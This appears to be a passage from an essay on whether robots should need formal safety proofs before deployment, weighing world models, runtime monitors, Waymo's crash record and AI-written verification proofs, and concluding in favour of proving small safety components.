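Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The model has to include everything that could really happen, and may include things that couldn't.

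A model can also leave out some details. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to model. Its engineers approximated the rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error limit. She suggests that a monitor could compare it with real data and switch to a backup controller if the two diverged. A safety guarantee would need either a certified error limit or a monitor that reacts in time.

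She agrees that the weights of large networks are intractable, but says the approach seeks guarantees about the formal world model instead. She also rejects the choice between absolute proof and a mere estimate, because a proof can establish that a probability is below 1 per cent. She would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a certificate to a particular machine. That could show which network a robot is running, but someone would still have to inspect physical parts such as the brakes.

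The difficulty of a proof, and what it guarantees, depend on the property chosen, as a dispute about DNA synthesis shows. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that he and Max Tegmark proposed only to check sequences against a list that a biosafety board might approve. A gatekeeper could similarly restrict a kitchen robot to approved objects and forces. The check would be easy to prove correct, but the people who write the list could still get it wrong.

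Ammann also says the approach works best where the science is well understood and chaotic dynamics don't dominate, as in some problems of managing power grids and supply chains. It works less well where outcomes depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. A household robot may have to work around a toddler in the kitchen, so her argument gives little support to a general requirement for proof in household robots. It does support proving that a simple backup controller can take over in time.

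In a response below the post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the programme "vaporware" and doubts that anyone can produce models that are both sound and useful. He adds that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This goes too far, because a guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check whether they still hold. His demand for a demonstration is fairer. The cart in the crowd shows that a sound model can be useful for a simple machine, but nothing comparable exists for a robot that cooks or lifts patients.

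### Useful machines that nobody fully understood

Roboticists are having a related argument about theory. At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation", and *Science Robotics* published the debate under that title (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025).

According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for relying on data, pointing out that people built sailing ships, combustion engines, aeroplanes and early computers long before they fully understood the science. Rus said that first-principles models can't capture tasks such as folding laundry or working safely with a person on an assembly line. If she is right, proofs based on such models would be impossible for the robots that work most closely with people. A proof could instead use a model learned from data, but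 that model would need its own evidence of accuracy.

Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued that models still matter. Kaelbling warned that without them "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't", and said that safety-critical applications need more than trial and error. Animesh Garg wanted to combine models with learning from data. He described robots trained purely on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physics-informed model could have predicted.

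By July 2026, Tedrake thought practice had moved far ahead of theory. In Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026), he says roboticists have become "almost like behavioral scientists", who build things they don't fully understand and then probe them to find out what happened. He says that if engineers train a simulated robot to walk on stairs, bumps and a few other obstacles, the real robot can "somehow" walk over almost anything. He still wants to know why, partly because the field's progress may stall one day.

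Nobody asked Tedrake or the debaters whether the law should require proof. But a field that studies its machines by experiment can offer statistics more easily than theorems. Requiring proof for the whole robot would exclude a walking controller that works well for reasons nobody can yet explain.

People built useful engines and bridges before they had the theory to explain them, but many of these killed people when boilers exploded or bridges collapsed. This history shows that a machine can be useful before anyone understands it, but not that it is safe enough to put among people.

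### Drivers, surgeons and the cost of delay

Society trusts drivers and surgeons on the basis of training, examinations, supervision and past performance, without proof that they will never make a fatal mistake. It may therefore seem inconsistent to require such proof for a robot.

A human driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about people. An adult who stops for pedestrians in daylight will almost certainly recognise one in a wheelchair or a Halloween costume, but a network that passes the same test may not. Copies of a network also make the same mistakes, unlike human drivers. These differences are reasons to ask for more evidence from robots than from people, but they don't show that the evidence must be a proof.

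Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. By Waymo's own comparison, its driverless taxis have been in about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. If the taxi trips replaced human driving, keeping the taxis off the road until they were proved safe would have let those crashes happen. The gap is large enough that moderate errors in the comparison would not reverse this conclusion.

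The argument from delay works only if the new machine is safer than what it replaces, and most of Waymo's evidence for that came after release. A robot that lifts patients might prevent thousands of back injuries among nurses, but it might also drop more patients than nurses do. Regulators need some evidence about both effects before they can tell whether waiting would lead to more deaths or fewer. Trials that start with a few supervised robots and expand gradually could provide it, although the fleet calculation above shows that such trials can set only weak limits on the risk at first.

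### The falling cost of proofs

The labor of writing proofs used to be a strong practical objection to requiring them, even for software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, verifying a robot with half a million lines of code would take more than 1,100 person-years.

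Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification cheaper. A language model may write an invalid proof, but a small program can check it and make the model try again, so nobody has to trust the model. Five months later, Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, still described verified code as too expensive for most production software.

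In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

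EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that programs at 239 test entry points exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. This guarantee is narrower than that of seL4, whose proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, because a program could exit normally and still return the wrong answer every time. Even so, the cost objection is now much weaker for software.

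A robot's safety filter is a good target for such proofs. For example, suppose the cart's filter measures speed in millimetres per second and calculates the stopping distance as v²/4,000. At 2 m/s, v² is 4,000,000 and the distance is 1,000 millimetres. But if the program stores v² in 16 bits, it can only count to 65,535 before starting again from zero, so it would store 2,304. Although the formula is right, the program would calculate a stopping distance of less than a millimetre and let the cart drive into the wall. Testers might miss the fault if they only tried speeds up to 0.25 m/s, where the calculation still works. A proof that the program computes the formula correctly at every permitted speed would catch it.

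Engineers could also prove that the filter never crashes and leaves the network driving without it. If AI systems can do most of the work of writing such proofs, manufacturers will find it harder to argue that proving a small safety component correct costs too much.

### Why a cheap proof doesn't supply a kitchen

Claude's proofs rely on a model of a chip whose designers published exactly what each instruction does. If a chip behaves differently, it is faulty and the manufacturer can replace it. Kitchens have no such specification, so a proof about a kitchen robot has to rely on a model that may leave out ordinary conditions, such as oil on the floor or a child under the table.

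AI systems can also help with modelling. Ammann suggests using them to draft formal models and find surprising cases that a specification overlooks. They might well identify the child under the table. But they can't work out how slippery a particular floor is without measurements, or predict with certainty how a crowd will react to a new robot before people have met one. Dickson similarly says that AI is likely to help with theorem proving, but that the greater difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification.

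People who use AI to write proofs report something similar. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They write for a verification company, which has an interest in promoting proofs. Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that it found a mistake in the definitions its proofs relied on, which had weakened one of its theorems. A proof checker can't detect that kind of mistake, because the weaker theorem may still be true.

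Tedrake learned about specifications as a high-school intern in a Ford paint shop. He wrote code to switch off the ventilation fans if something went wrong, such as someone tripping over a network cable, because he thought that was the safe response. According to his account in Automated, the temperature in the paint booth then rose from about 81 to 82 degrees Fahrenheit, the limit at which union rules let workers walk off the line. A proof could have confirmed that the code always stopped the fans as he intended, but it would not have revealed the temperature limit.

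### False confidence

A proof can make people trust a product too much, as happened with the VIPER chip in the 1980s. The same can happen with AI-written proofs. kirancodes.me describes a data-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the Lean language. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of a test that ran the program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime software that Lean programs depend on.

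In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification and thinks AI has made it mainstream. But hearing that a system is "formally verified" doesn't reassure him, because people use the phrase for many different things.

A legal requirement could make this problem worse by giving manufacturers a reason to choose theorems that are easy to prove. The cart's manufacturer could assume a dry floor, perfect sensors and an empty corridor, produce a valid proof within a day, and satisfy a law that required only a proof. Regulators would also have to judge the starting states, disturbances, model and unsafe states, and reject assumptions that don't match the hospital. That work resembles assessing a safety case, so regulators couldn't avoid such assessments by requiring proof.

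### A requirement that could work

Proof that the whole robot is safe would be a bad general condition of deployment. It would exclude machines that have strong evidence of safety from actual use, such as Waymo's taxis, while admitting simple machines for which only narrow theorems have been proved. Requiring such proof makes sense only where there is a good model of the robot and its environment and failure would be catastrophic.

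Requiring proof of a safety component is much easier to justify when its job depends on a few measurable quantities and the robot has a simple way to become safe. The cart and an arm bolted to the floor both qualify. The manufacturer would have to prove that the filter's logic and code are correct, then measure stopping distances, sensor errors and delays to support the proof's assumptions. A quantified bound would cover what the proof can't, such as how often the scanner fails to detect a person. The safety case would have to explain how the proof, measurements and bound fit together and which hazards they leave out, such as hot pans and bleach.

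Humanoids are the difficult case because their safe state, standing still, depends on a learned balance controller, so for now they have no simple component to prove. A strict rule would keep them away from people until someone proves that a backup controller can hold them upright or lower them gently. That seems a modest loss in a kitchen or a hospital corridor, where an arm on a wide, wheeled base could do much of the same work and stay upright without power. The loss would be greater where robots have to climb stairs or ladders. Regulators could reasonably accept a statistical bound from trials there instead of a proof, provided that people stay where a falling robot can't hit them.
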